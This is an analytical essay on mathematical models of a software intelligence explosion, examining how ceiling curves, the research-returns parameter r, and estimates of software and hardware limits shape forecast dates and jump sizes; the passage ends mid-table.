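With the lower Gompertz ceiling, A passes 100 only after t = 2, when the equation without a ceiling gives infinity. The choice of curve changes the peak pace by a factor of 12 at the lower ceiling and 25 at the higher one, although the total jump is the same. Ord defends the equation without a ceiling on the grounds that it may still fit most of the climb. That defence therefore works for a hard stop or a logistic ceiling, but not for a Gompertz ceiling, which slows growth long before A nears the ceiling.

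With a Gompertz slowdown, the growth rate peaks when A is 0.43/(m − 1) OOMs below the ceiling, where m is the growth exponent. That distance is 0.9 OOMs for m = 1.5, so progress accelerates for most of the climb, and 1.1 OOMs for m = 1.39, the value from Chan and colleagues' estimates. But for m = 1.05, which follows from Davidson and Houlden's medians, it is 8.7 OOMs. If the ceiling were less than 8.7 OOMs above the starting level, the growth rate would fall from the first day, even though r is above 1 and the same model without a ceiling would go to infinity. A gradual ceiling can therefore prevent a weak explosion altogether, while a hard stop at the same height would let progress accelerate until it reached the ceiling.

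When acceleration is strong and the ceiling is sudden, other inputs affect the date far more than the ceiling does. In Chan and colleagues' example, A first doubles in 4.5 months and becomes infinite after 19 months. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* shows that A becomes infinite after 16.65 months if 4.5 months is instead the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate, because growth then speeds up before the first doubling is complete. That change in definition moves the date by more than two months, while moving a hard stop from 10^4 to 10^8 in the same model changes the end of the run by about two weeks.

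Chance also affects the date. The paper replaces smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times, more often as A rises. If each improvement doubles A, the paper's formulas give an average infinite date of 19 months, with a standard deviation of about 7 months. If each adds 10%, the standard deviation is about 2.3 months. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, but they suggest that even someone who knew every parameter exactly could not predict the date to within two weeks, which is the difference the ceiling makes.

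### A general damping term

Ord proposes another way to extend the logistic curve to accelerating growth. He writes the logistic as kA − kA²/K, which is ordinary growth minus a damping term that starts small and eventually catches up. For growth of any form f(A), he suggests the same pattern:

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

Progress stops when the two terms are equal, at f(A) = K, which is usually a different point from A = K. If f(A) = A^1.5 and K = 10,000, A levels off at about 464, so a forecaster who took K for the ceiling would wrongly expect A to reach 1,000. Raising K to 10^8 puts the ceiling at about 215,000, which is 5.3 OOMs above the start rather than 8.

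This is because K is a level of A in the ordinary logistic equation, but in the general form it is a speed, the undamped rate of progress at which growth ends. The difference matters even for exponential growth, where f(A) = kA and the ceiling is K/k, which equals K only if k is 1. Growth of tenfold a year means k = 2.3 with time in years and k = 0.19 with time in months, so a modeller who switches from years to months without converting K makes the ceiling twelve times higher.

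The same K also limits how fast A can rise. The right-hand side peaks at K/4, when f(A) is half of K. In the example with K = 10,000, A's growth peaks at 2,500 per unit of time, when A is about 292. A modeller cannot change the ceiling or the top speed separately without also changing f.

To put the ceiling at a chosen level A*, the modeller can set K equal to f(A*). The equation then reads

dA/dt = f(A)[1 − f(A)/f(A*)]

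For f(A) = A^1.5, progress one OOM below the ceiling runs at 97% of its undamped speed, compared with 90% for a plain logistic factor. The stronger the acceleration, the more suddenly this form ends it. The form assumes even less warning than the logistic does, though it may look like a neutral generalisation of it.

Ord also gives a broader version, dA/dt = f(A) − g(A), where the damping g must be close to zero at the start and smaller than f until the two meet at A*. All three curves above fit this description. For a hard stop, g stays at zero until A* and then jumps to f. For the Gompertz curve, g is kA log A / log K, which is exactly zero at A = 1 and grows from the first step. Ord's conditions fix where A stops but not how it slows down, so the general argument for a ceiling gives no reason to prefer one set of dates in the tables over another.

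### When the ceiling decides the date and when it decides the jump

The ceiling determines both the date and the size of the jump if it is below the milestone, or only slightly above it on a smooth curve. With a hard stop or a logistic curve, a ceiling more than about one order of magnitude above the milestone has almost no effect on the date and determines only the size of the jump. With a Gompertz curve, even a ceiling much further above the milestone affects both, though its effect on the date fades as the ceiling rises.

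The size of the jump in a forecast also depends on the period covered, because A may not get near the ceiling in that time. Suppose again that growth starts at tenfold a year and does not accelerate, and that the forecast covers ten years. With a hard stop, A gains 6 OOMs if the ceiling is at 6, and 10 OOMs if it is at 11 or 16, so the choice between the two higher ceilings makes no difference over that decade. With a Gompertz curve, A gains 4.9, 6.6 and 7.4 OOMs for ceilings at 6, 11 and 16, so each ceiling gives a different result even though A has not reached any of them.

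Accelerating growth with a sudden ceiling is the opposite case. If dA/dt = A^1.5, A reaches any hard ceiling before t = 2, so a forecast that covers that date always includes the whole jump. The size of the jump then depends only on the ceiling, and the date of any milestone well below the ceiling depends on the starting speed and the exponent.

If the forecaster is unsure about the ceiling, the choice of curve also affects the spread of dates. Davidson and Houlden draw the distance to the ceiling from a uniform distribution between 6 and 16 OOMs. All of the sampled ceilings are above a milestone 3 OOMs up, but a fifth are below one 8 OOMs up, so a fifth of the runs never reach that milestone and its average date is infinite. If growth starts at tenfold a year and doesn't accelerate, the median time to reach it is 8 years with a hard stop and 14.3 years with a Gompertz curve.

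## A model in which research returns shrink towards a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden lower r, the returns to software research, a little every time software doubles, whereas these three curves multiply the growth rate by a factor that shrinks near the ceiling. Progress in their model can speed up and then slow down within one run, and the turning point depends on both r and the distance to the ceiling. When a reader complained about the model's complexity under Forethought's post on the online forum LessWrong, Davidson replied that it was four lines of code.

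### One doubling at a time

The simulation steps from one doubling of software to the next, and two equations do most of the work:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

next r = last r − r₀/N

Here p is the product λα from the law of motion. At p = 0.3, doubling the AI labour working in parallel raises the pace of progress by 23%. The starting value of r, at full automation, is r₀, and N is the number of times software can double before it reaches the ceiling.

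The first equation restates the law of motion, with m = 1 + p(1 − 1/r). On its own, it would still produce growth to infinity for any r above 1. The second equation prevents this by subtracting the same amount from r at every doubling, so r reaches 0 at the ceiling, where more research no longer improves software.

Because r enters the first equation as 1/r, the fall in r slows growth only slightly at first but much more later. With p at 0.3, the doubling time stops shrinking once r falls to 1. At r = 0.6 each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, at 0.2 it takes 2.3 times as long, and at 0.1 it takes 6.5 times as long, so most runs stall well below the ceiling.

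### The inputs

Davidson and Houlden run the model many times, drawing four inputs at random and holding the number of chips fixed.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Gain from parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

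For the first three inputs, every doubling within the range is equally likely. This puts 58% of the draws of r above 1, which is the source of the paper's "about 60%" chance of acceleration. For the ceiling, every year within the range is equally likely.

The initial speed-up depends on what full automation means. Davidson and Houlden define it as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Three ways of surveying AI researchers gave speed-ups of 10, 21 and 28. A simple formula gives 15, because 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI systems will already have found the easiest improvements by then. A commenter on Forethought's post objected that half of the inputs to this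 estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies.

The authors sample r and p separately, although both contain λα. They argue that the best data are about r itself, so a higher p should change their estimate of β and not of r. The implied β, which is p/r, can then fall anywhere between 0.04 and 1.5.

### How high the pace can rise

If N is large, the steps blend into a smooth curve and a short calculation gives the peak pace. Let u be the fraction of the N doublings completed so far. Then r has fallen to r₀(1 − u), and adding up the changes in doubling time gives the pace relative to its starting value:

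pace = 2^(pN[u + ln(1 − u)/r₀])

The first term in the square brackets is the benefit of extra AI labour. The second is negative, because it is the rising cost of each further improvement. The pace stops rising when r has fallen to 1, which happens at

u = 1 − 1/r₀

Putting this value back into the equation gives

peak pace = 2^(pN[1 − (1 + ln r₀)/r₀])

With a hard stop at the same ceiling, r would stay at r₀ all the way up and the peak would be 2^(pN[1 − 1/r₀]). The next table compares the two cases for p = 0.3, with the starting pace set to 1.

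| r at the start | Share of the distance covered at the peak | Peak, N = 40 | Hard stop, N = 40 | Peak, N = 80 | Hard stop, N = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.13 | 4 | 1.28 | 16 |
| 2.4 | 58% | 6.2 | 128 | 38 | 16,384 |
| 3.6 | 72% | 21 | 406 | 444 | 165,000 |

With shrinking returns, the explosion hardly happens at the median r. The pace never gets more than 28% above its starting value, even if software has room to double 80 times, because r starts at only 1.2 and falls to 1 in the first sixth of the climb. When r starts close to 1, the exponent in the peak formula is roughly pN(r₀ − 1)²/2, compared with roughly pN(r₀ − 1) for a hard stop, so a small margin above 1 raises the peak much less when returns shrink.

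This rule also slows progress earlier than a Gompertz curve does. If r stayed at 1.2 and a Gompertz factor with p = 0.3 and N = 80 slowed progress instead, the pace would peak at 2.1 times its starting value.

The result is different when r starts high, because r then stays above 1 for most of the climb. With p = 0.3 and N = 80, the pace rises at least tenfold for any r₀ above about 1.9, which covers 29% of the draws. With a hard stop, it would rise that much for any r₀ above 1.16, or 52% of the draws. Even with this ceiling, speeds at the top of the range are hard to believe. If the first doubling takes 11 days and r starts at 3.6, software doubles every 37 minutes at the peak.

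### From years to doublings

The paper estimates the distance to the ceiling in years of recent AI progress, but the simulation needs a number of doublings. A footnote converts one to the other by assuming four doublings of effective compute a year, so a ceiling 11 years away would be N = 44 doublings away. The published pseudocode takes the number of doublings as given and doesn't show the conversion.

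The published results must be based on more than four software doublings for each year of distance to the ceiling. Four a year is the rate implied by software's recent doubling time of three months. Davidson and Houlden credit software with only half of AI progress, so they count one year of AI progress as two years of software progress, or eight doublings. At four doublings a year, the highest ceiling, 16 years away, would allow only 64 doublings, and no run could produce more than eight years of AI progress. But they report an 18% chance of at least ten years of progress within a single year.

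The two figures agree if each doubling of effective compute counts as two doublings of software, the same ratio that the authors use to convert training efficiency into software. At eight doublings a year, N runs from 48 to 128, with a middle value of 88. (Tenfold growth is really 3.3 doublings rather than four, so these values are about a fifth too high for a ceiling stated in OOMs.)

In the smooth version of the model, with N = 88 and the other inputs at their medians, the first doubling of software takes 11 days. The pace of improvement peaks at 1.3 times its starting value after about four and a half months, and returns to that starting value after about nine months. By the end of the first year, software has doubled about 35 times, equivalent to 4.4 years of recent AI progress. The second year adds only about 1.4 years of such progress. After two and a half years, software is improving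 no faster than it did before full automation, and it has covered only 55% of the distance to the ceiling.

The height of the ceiling modestly affects progress in that first year. The median run makes about 3.3 years of progress in the first year if the ceiling is 6 years of progress away, and about 5.1 if it is 16 years away. Under this rule, the distance to the ceiling is a poor guide to the capability jump, because even after several years the gain would be far short of the full 11 OOMs.

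### Where the median r comes from

The median of 1.2 is the result of a starting estimate and five adjustments.

| Step | Median r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces smarter systems | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| No growth in the scale of the hardware | 1.7 |
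| Returns get worse before full automation | 1.2 |

The starting estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Each time the number of computer vision researchers doubled, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times. Davidson and Houlden multiply this number by 2 to account for the smarter systems that more efficient training makes possible. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a multiplier of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5, so they settled on 2.

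This is the hardest of the five adjustments to defend from data. A commenter on Forethought's post argued that AI systems smarter than any human might make discoveries that no number of ordinary researchers could make, so past data on researchers would be weak evidence about them. Davidson agreed that smarter systems would probably account for most of the progress. He asks how many average researchers would match one who is slightly better, and assumes that each further step up in ability is worth as much as the first. Treating the result as extra copies also requires assuming that more copies keep helping without limit. He considers that unrealistic for literal copies, but hopes that the errors in the two assumptions roughly cancel out.

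His median inputs imply that ten times more effective compute in training makes researchers about four times as productive. He checked this against a separate calculation, based on a survey of researchers at AI companies, which gave 2.2 times. He took the gap as a sign that he may have given smarter systems too much weight. But the lower figure implied that doubling effective training compute was worth less than doubling the number of copies, which seemed wrong to him.

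The third step, from 2.8 to 4, covers techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolding. The paper then lowers r to 3 because a fixed stock of chips limits the number of experiments. The cut is fairly small because, in the paper's view, the most useful experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Companies have not been able to run more experiments of that size in recent years either, since the biggest runs have grown along with the supply of chips.

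The largest cut to r, from 3 to 1.7, allows for scale. Researchers have had access to ever larger computers, and each new size may have brought its own easy improvements. In a software explosion there would be no new sizes. Davidson and Houlden estimate the effect by comparing two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI measured the computing power needed to reach one fixed level of performance and calculated that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Eth and Davidson report that the computing power needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16, which treats the whole gap between the two studies as an effect of scale, although the studies used different methods. They note that OpenAI's measure does not hold hardware constant either, because the computing power needed fell over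 the period, so progress on fixed hardware might be slightly faster.

They also estimate r by counting only progress towards systems that need less compute, not progress towards smarter ones. That gives a range of 1 to 2, and they still think a value above 1 is fairly likely. Epoch AI's figures for the efficiency of other kinds of program are more scattered, with 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.6 for a standard logic problem. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that existing estimates put substantial probability above 1, but objects that they rest on weak data and misspecified models. It proposes targeted experiments instead.

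### How the ceiling enters twice

The last adjustment, from 1.7 to 1.2, already assumes a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden note that returns diminish faster in most fields than they have in software, and suppose that software will become more like those fields. They place the ceiling about 10 OOMs away and reduce r by the same amount, 0.17, for each OOM. They expect training algorithms to improve by about 3 OOMs by 2030, so they subtract 0.5. The simulation then starts with r at 1.2 and applies the same kind of decline again as software approaches the ceiling.

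It is fine to use the rule both before and after full automation if returns really do fall in this way. But using it before full automation matters a great deal, because that affects the starting value of r. With p = 0.3 and N = 88, the pace would rise to 6.2 times its initial value if r started at 1.7, compared with 1.3 times if r started at 1.2. Someone who doubts that returns shrink steadily should therefore change the starting value as well as the rule.

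The distance to the ceiling also differs between the two uses. In the cut, the ceiling is 10 OOMs above today's software, but in the simulation it is 11 OOMs above the software at full automation. The authors estimate that software at full automation will be 3 OOMs above today's, which would put the simulation's ceiling 14 OOMs from today. With a ceiling at that distance, r would decline steadily from 1.7 to 1.34 over the first 3 OOMs, and the peak pace in the median run would be 1.9 times the starting value.

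A consistent version would also link r to the ceiling in every run, because r falls less before full automation if the ceiling is distant. r would start at 1.13 if the ceiling were 6 OOMs beyond full automation, and at 1.43 if it were 16 OOMs beyond. In the median run, the peak pace would then range from 1.07 to 3.9 times its starting value, depending on the ceiling. The simulation instead draws r and the ceiling separately, and with r at 1.2 the corresponding range is only 1.16 to 1.48. Separate draws make the ceiling look less important than the authors' reasoning implies.

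### What the simulation predicts

The headline results give the chance that software alone produces a certain amount of AI progress within a short period. In the gradual-boost variant, the simulation starts before full automation.

| Amount of progress | Main model, within 1 year | Main model, within 4 months | Gradual boost, within 1 year | Gradual boost, within 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% | 59% | 48% |
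| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% | 32% | 24% |

The authors ask readers to trust at most one significant figure.

Acceleration contributes little to the 57%. Three years of AI progress is 24 doublings of software, which a company would complete in a year if software progress ran at a steady six times its recent pace. The initial speed-up is at least sixfold in 60% of the draws. A model with a constant pace after full automation would therefore have produced almost the same answer.

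Acceleration matters much more for the other results. Ten years of progress within four months requires software progress to average 60 times its recent pace. The initial speed-up is never more than 32, so every run that counts towards that 12% must have accelerated. Those runs need a high r and a distant ceiling, and the shape of the slowdown matters most in them.

Davidson tested how strongly these results depend on the ceiling after a commenter on Forethought's post questioned the upper end of the ceiling's range. He raised the upper bound by 6 orders of magnitude and reran the simulation. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points, and the chance of 15 years of progress within four months rose from about zero to about 10%. He thought the higher bound was reasonable, though it seemed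 too high to him.

Davidson and Houlden also conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times faster than today and might be more than ten times faster, but will not be 30 times faster without a major change of paradigm. The last conclusion follows from the inputs, since 30 years of recent progress is about 30 OOMs of effective compute and no run has a ceiling more than 16 OOMs away. Even a ceiling 30 OOMs away would be too close, because under this rule progress stalls before reaching it. They think such speeds would more likely come from a new kind of AI that makes enormous progress without large increases in effective compute, which the model does not cover.

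The paper illustrates these amounts of progress with a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt about what six years of progress, a millionfold increase in effective compute, would mean. A company might go from 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times faster than a human, to 30 million systems thinking 120 times faster. Each would surpass the best human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and the median expert. The paper also translates the median forecast of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, into roughly ten years of progress in 13 months. The paper's own model gives about a 20% chance of faster progress than that.

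### Starting before full automation

The main simulation begins with a sudden speed-up, although AI will presumably have been helping with research for years by then. In the gradual-boost variant, AI at first adds 10% to the pace of software progress, and the boost grows over five years to the value drawn for full automation. Because this variant starts earlier, Davidson and Houlden undo the last cut to r, returning its median to 1.7, and move the ceiling 3 OOMs further away, to a median distance of 14 OOMs.

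The chance of ten years of progress in one year almost doubles, to 32%, in the gradual version, although a gradual start might be expected to use up the easy improvements and make the later explosion smaller. Davidson explained under Forethought's post that the new inputs cause the increase. With the old inputs, the gradual version gives a slower takeoff than the main one. So the main model's allowance for earlier progress (a lower r and a nearer ceiling) reduces the chance of a very large explosion by more than simulating that progress does.

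The variant may also overestimate the explosion. Its pseudocode uses the same factor, 2^(p(1/r − 1)), from the first day. That factor assumes research labour is proportional to software, which is true only once AI does all the research. With the variant's median inputs, software in the published equations passes the halfway point to the ceiling in less than two years, more than three years before the boost reaches full strength. If the code works the same way, much of the variant's explosion happens while humans still do a large part of the work.

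### In which direction the rule could be wrong

Davidson and Houlden warn that their assumption about falling returns "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might collapse far below the ceiling, perhaps because the next several orders of magnitude of progress require huge experiments that a fixed stock of chips cannot run. Or they might hold up almost to the ceiling.

Evidence on algorithms in general doesn't settle the matter. Eth and Davidson cite a study of many classes of algorithm, in which close to half gained almost no efficiency on very large problems over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. AI software combines many methods, and if they reach their limits one by one, overall returns might fall steadily even though each method stops improving suddenly. But researchers might also keep replacing exhausted methods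 with new ones, which could keep r high for a long time.

Some readers thought so much uncertainty made the exercise misleading. One commenter on Forethought's post argued that a simulation with probability distributions looks far more rigorous than its inputs, and that casual readers would overestimate the evidence for the forecast. Davidson removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of what it evaluates, but defended the equations because they let others see what follows from the assumptions and try their own. He accepted that the true uncertainty about the ceiling is much wider than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

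The median run changes more if returns fall later than the model assumes than if they fall sooner. If returns fall twice as fast, so that r reaches 0 halfway to the present ceiling, the first year produces a little over three years of progress instead of 4.4. If r instead stays at 1.2 until software is one OOM below the ceiling, the doublings keep getting shorter, and software makes ten years of progress in a little over ten months. This change alone takes the median run past a threshold that the published model gives only an 18% chance of reaching.

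## How far away the ceiling is placed

Davidson and Houlden estimate that the ceiling on software is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above its level at full automation. To get this range, they estimate how much more computation AI training needs than human learning does, and then how far human learning falls short of the best possible learning.

### From full automation to human learning

Computer scientists measure computation in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Davidson and Houlden put the brain's computation at the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second. Thirty years of learning is about a billion seconds, so a person uses about 10^24 FLOP to become an expert. Davidson and Houlden assume that a company trains the AI that brings full automation with 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest developer could manage by the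 end of the decade. If the finished system does as much useful research per FLOP as a human expert, AI training uses 10,000 times more computation than a person does to reach the same result. That leaves 4 orders of magnitude to gain before AI learns as efficiently as people. Both figures are uncertain, so they widen the estimate to between 2 and 6 orders of magnitude.

The assumption about research per FLOP comes from their definition of full automation. A company that spends 10^28 FLOP on training over about four months has 10^21 FLOP a second, as much as a million brains. Divided among 1,000 human researchers, that is a thousand brains' worth of computation each, which is close to the definition's 30 copies at 30 times human speed.

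Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, places the ceiling higher if companies need more computation to reach full automation, which leaves more room for an explosion afterwards. It starts from a then hypothetical GPT-6 trained with 10^29 FLOP. The gap to human learning is then 5 orders of magnitude, and the estimate for software as a whole is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. If 10^26 FLOP had been enough, the gap to human learning would be only 2 orders of magnitude.

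### From human learning to the best possible learning

For the distance beyond the brain, Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which a machine could learn more efficiently than a person.

| Source of the gain | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10 times | 100,000 times |
| More relevant data | 3 times | 10 times |
| Better data | 3 times | 300 times |
| Freedom from biological constraints | 3 times | 100 times |
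| Combining the strengths of different people | 3 times | 10 times |
| Better learning rules | 3 times | 30 times |
| Better coordination | 3 times | 10 times |

The figures for data are partly based on observation. A machine-learning expert spends at most eight hours a day studying anything relevant to AI research, and a machine could study for all 24, which already gives a factor of 3. People also learn much faster when an outstanding teacher has organised the material. AI systems could prepare even better material, including demonstrations of work beyond any human's ability.

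Biology restricts the brain in ways that don't apply to software. Signals cross it slowly, and each connection between neurons adjusts itself using only nearby information, whereas a training algorithm can update a whole network at once. The brain also can't reuse the same connection strengths in several places, the way transformers do. But computer hardware has constraints too, such as the time and energy needed to move data in and out of memory. Evolution also developed the brain's hardware and learning methods together, whereas a software explosion on existing chips could change only the software.

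The factor for differences between people comes from a rough calculation that doubling the computation in lifetime learning adds about 30 IQ points. If combining the best human genes could add 100 points, that would be equivalent to about ten times the computation. The last two factors are harder to check. Evolution searches blindly, and the human genome holds at most about 10^9 bits, so AI could write far more complicated learning rules than the genome could contain. Copies of an AI system could also exchange their internal states directly, while people have to put their thoughts into words.

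### Multiplying seven guesses

The low figures multiply to about 7,300, or 3.9 OOMs, and the high figures to 9 × 10^13, or almost 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden consider 14 extremely high and suspect they counted some gains twice, so they cut it to 10. Adding the gap between AI training and human learning gives the range from 6 to 16 OOMs.

They first summed the high figures to 12 orders of magnitude. After a LessWrong reader recounted and got 14, Davidson corrected the sum but left the final figure at 10. This raised the allowance for double counting from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10,000, although nobody had found any new overlap.

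Some of these factors probably overlap. More data, more relevant data and better data may partly be substitutes, since a learner with excellent lessons needs fewer of them. Some people may learn faster because their brains have better learning rules, in which case the rows for human differences and learning rules describe the same gain. If the three data factors overlapped completely, only the largest would count. If the same were also true of biological constraints, human differences and learning rules, the distance beyond the brain would be 2 to 8 OOMs, and the whole distance 4 to 14. That much overlap would lower both ends of the range, whereas the published cut lowers only the top.

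Adding up the extremes also assumes that every guess is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, high guesses would partly cancel low ones. If there were also no double counting, and every value in each range were equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the whole distance would average 12.9 OOMs and lie between about 10 and 16 in 90% of cases. It would be below 9 in less than 2% of cases, but the simulation draws a ceiling below 9 in 30% of its runs. The errors are probably partly correlated, because the same few people made most of the guesses and may have been too optimistic or too cautious throughout.

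### A law for language models applied to the brain

The largest factor, up to 100,000 for more data, has the most mathematical support. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found that developers make the best use of a given amount of computation by training a language model on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 10^14 synapses as parameters and count one data point per second of life, or about 10^9 in thirty years. By the Chinchilla rule, the brain is severely undertrained, because it would need more than 60 million years to receive 20 data points per synapse.

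They then ask how much less computation a well-balanced model would need to perform as well as one with the brain's proportions. The answer is over 5 orders of magnitude less when read off a chart, and 4.5 when calculated with code written by Tamay Besiroglu.

The Chinchilla formula itself gives a reason to distrust this number. With its published coefficients, it predicts that a network with 10^14 parameters trained on 10^9 tokens would do no better than one with about 250 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens. The smaller network is a sixth of the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. People learn far more than GPT-2 did, and from less data, so the formula doesn't describe how brains learn. The number also depends heavily on what counts as a data point. If the brain took in a hundred data points per second and still used 10^24 FLOP, the formula would give a saving of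 only about 20 times.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best balance for a brain may be completely different, and their low figure for this factor is only 10. They still find it very plausible that biology leaves the brain undertrained, because no animal lives long enough to keep learning for thousands of years. That seems a good reason to expect some gain, but it gives little indication of how large the gain would be. The range for this factor spans 4 of the 10 OOMs between the low and high totals.

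### More capable or just cheaper

Better training methods let a company train a more capable system with the same computation, or an equally capable one with less. Davidson and Houlden's range describes gains in capability at fixed computation. They think savings at fixed capability would run out much sooner, because reaching any given capability takes some minimum amount of computation. A saving of 16 OOMs would cut the 10^28 FLOP training run to 10^12 FLOP, which an ordinary graphics card can do in less than a second.

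But much of their evidence is about reaching the same performance with less computation. The 4 OOMs between AI training and human learning is a difference in the computation used to reach the same ability. The calculation for the undertrained brain estimates how little computation a model would need to match a fixed level of performance. Applying these numbers to gains in capability requires assuming that a method which achieves today's result with a tenth of the computation would also improve a larger system as much as ten times more computation would. That has often been roughly true, but some methods help small models more than large ones, and others do the reverse.

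Even if the distance in OOMs is right, it is hard to say how capable AI would be at the ceiling. The simulation assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep adding as much capability as it has in recent years. By the rough rule of 30 IQ points per doubling, 11 OOMs would add about 1,100 points, which is meaningless because IQ ranks people against one another. The last few OOMs before the ceiling might transform what AI can do or barely change it.

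### Is the range too narrow?

Another reader on LessWrong asked why better learning rules should give a 3- to 30-fold gain and not a gain of 300 or 3 million times. The known limits of physics hardly restrict the number. The reader also asked what ruled out a 3,000-fold gain from better data, and concluded that the paper contained no evidence about the limits that determine the size of an explosion.

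Davidson said he had interviewed people about ways to improve on the brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. He agreed that the figure for learning rules was especially ungrounded, because it covers every improvement not listed elsewhere. He had added it after a reviewer pointed out there could be more fundamental improvements, and leaving it out would have biased the estimate downwards.

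He argued that the exercise did contain some evidence. The interviews turned up several improvements beyond the brain that could be large, when they might have turned up no important ones. Readers can also follow the reasoning behind some of the figures, such as the share of a day that people spend on relevant study. He conceded that this would not persuade someone who already believed one of the factors was enormous. He also thought a week of research and expert interviews could improve the estimate substantially, which suggests that little work has gone into one of the model's most important numbers.

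After the exchange, Davidson added a warning to the paper that some factors could exceed their upper estimates. But the wider range he accepted would also include ceilings less than 6 OOMs away. The low figures assume at least a threefold gain from every item on the list, but any item could yield almost no gain.

### Is it too generous?

Gains of this size would also be far larger than any that researchers have measured in AI training. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell about a hundredfold in three years, and found no convincing example of a much larger gain at any level of performance. A gain of 11 OOMs would be a billion times larger than that hundredfold gain. Davidson and Houlden themselves give this as a reason for scepticism. They also mention that Erdil and Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software explosion would last for more than one OOM of algorithmic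 progress.

One reader replied that Epoch AI had measured savings at a fixed level of performance, where one would expect less room for savings. Davidson agreed that this weakened the objection, and knew of no data on gains in capability at fixed computation. He suggested collecting some by training the best model possible today with GPT-2's computing budget, then estimating how much computation the methods of GPT-2's time would have needed to match it.

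Modern language models are also too recent for anyone to have seen a gain of 11 OOMs in them, whether or not one is possible. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make training about three times more efficient each year, and at that rate 11 OOMs would take 23 years. The lack of precedent is therefore a reason for caution about the high end, but not strong evidence that the ceiling is near.

The same reader cited transistors as a precedent, since their cost fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson thought this less relevant because early transistors were much worse than anything evolution had produced. But he estimates that AI training also starts far behind the brain, by 2 to 6 OOMs. The history of transistors is therefore reasonable support for AI catching up with human learning, but much weaker support for the 4 to 10 OOMs beyond it.

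### Better chips

All these software estimates are for fixed hardware. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) add two more feedback loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. They estimate that software could add about 13 orders of magnitude of effective compute, chip technology another 6 and chip production on Earth another 5. Capturing all of the Sun's energy would add 9 more.

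Physics sets an actual limit on chip technology. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must give off a minimum amount of heat, which depends on the temperature. At room temperature, one joule of energy can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.

Forethought uses this to estimate the ceiling. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and produces 8, so it erases at least 8. Allowing a little more for intermediate steps gives about 10 erasures per operation, which puts the ceiling at 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Today's chips reach about 10^13, so they could improve by a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

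The least reliable number in this calculation is the 10 erasures per operation. Ordinary circuits erase information at every stage of a multiplication, so a real chip might never come close to 10. If it erased 300 bits per operation, the room for improvement would be 5 OOMs instead of 6.5. But Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information. Reversible computing, which uses circuits that can run backwards and lose no information, could in principle go beyond it.

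Most of this room lies outside present technology. Epoch AI estimates that chips of the current kind could become about 200 times more efficient, a little over 2 OOMs, and anything further would need a new kind of chip. The brain is not much help in placing the ceiling, because at 10^15 FLOP a second and 20 watts it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, only about five times better than today's chips.

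### More chips

The number of chips is limited by the energy available to run them. When Forethought published its note in March 2025, data centres used 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10 to 20% of that, or 0.1 to 0.3% of all electricity. Forethought supposes that AI's share could rise a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30%, and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy the economy captures about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available for AI by 300,000, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to 5.

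The world uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts. Three thousand times as much would be roughly a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet, and people, crops and wild plants need some of that too. Forethought leaves out regulation and other human constraints, so its 5 orders of magnitude are an estimate of what physics allows rather than what any society would choose to build. If AI's share of electricity has grown tenfold by the time of full automation, one of those 5 orders of magnitude will already have been used.

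The 9 OOMs from space come from capturing all of the Sun's output, nearly all of which misses the Earth. This would provide at least a billion times more energy than solar power on Earth could.

### How the room grows, and when

The three loops multiply one another, so their OOMs add up. Using Forethought's figures, and the delays that Davidson and colleagues describe:

| Source of improvement | Room (OOMs) | Running total | Main delay today |
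|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 | about 3 months to train a new frontier model |
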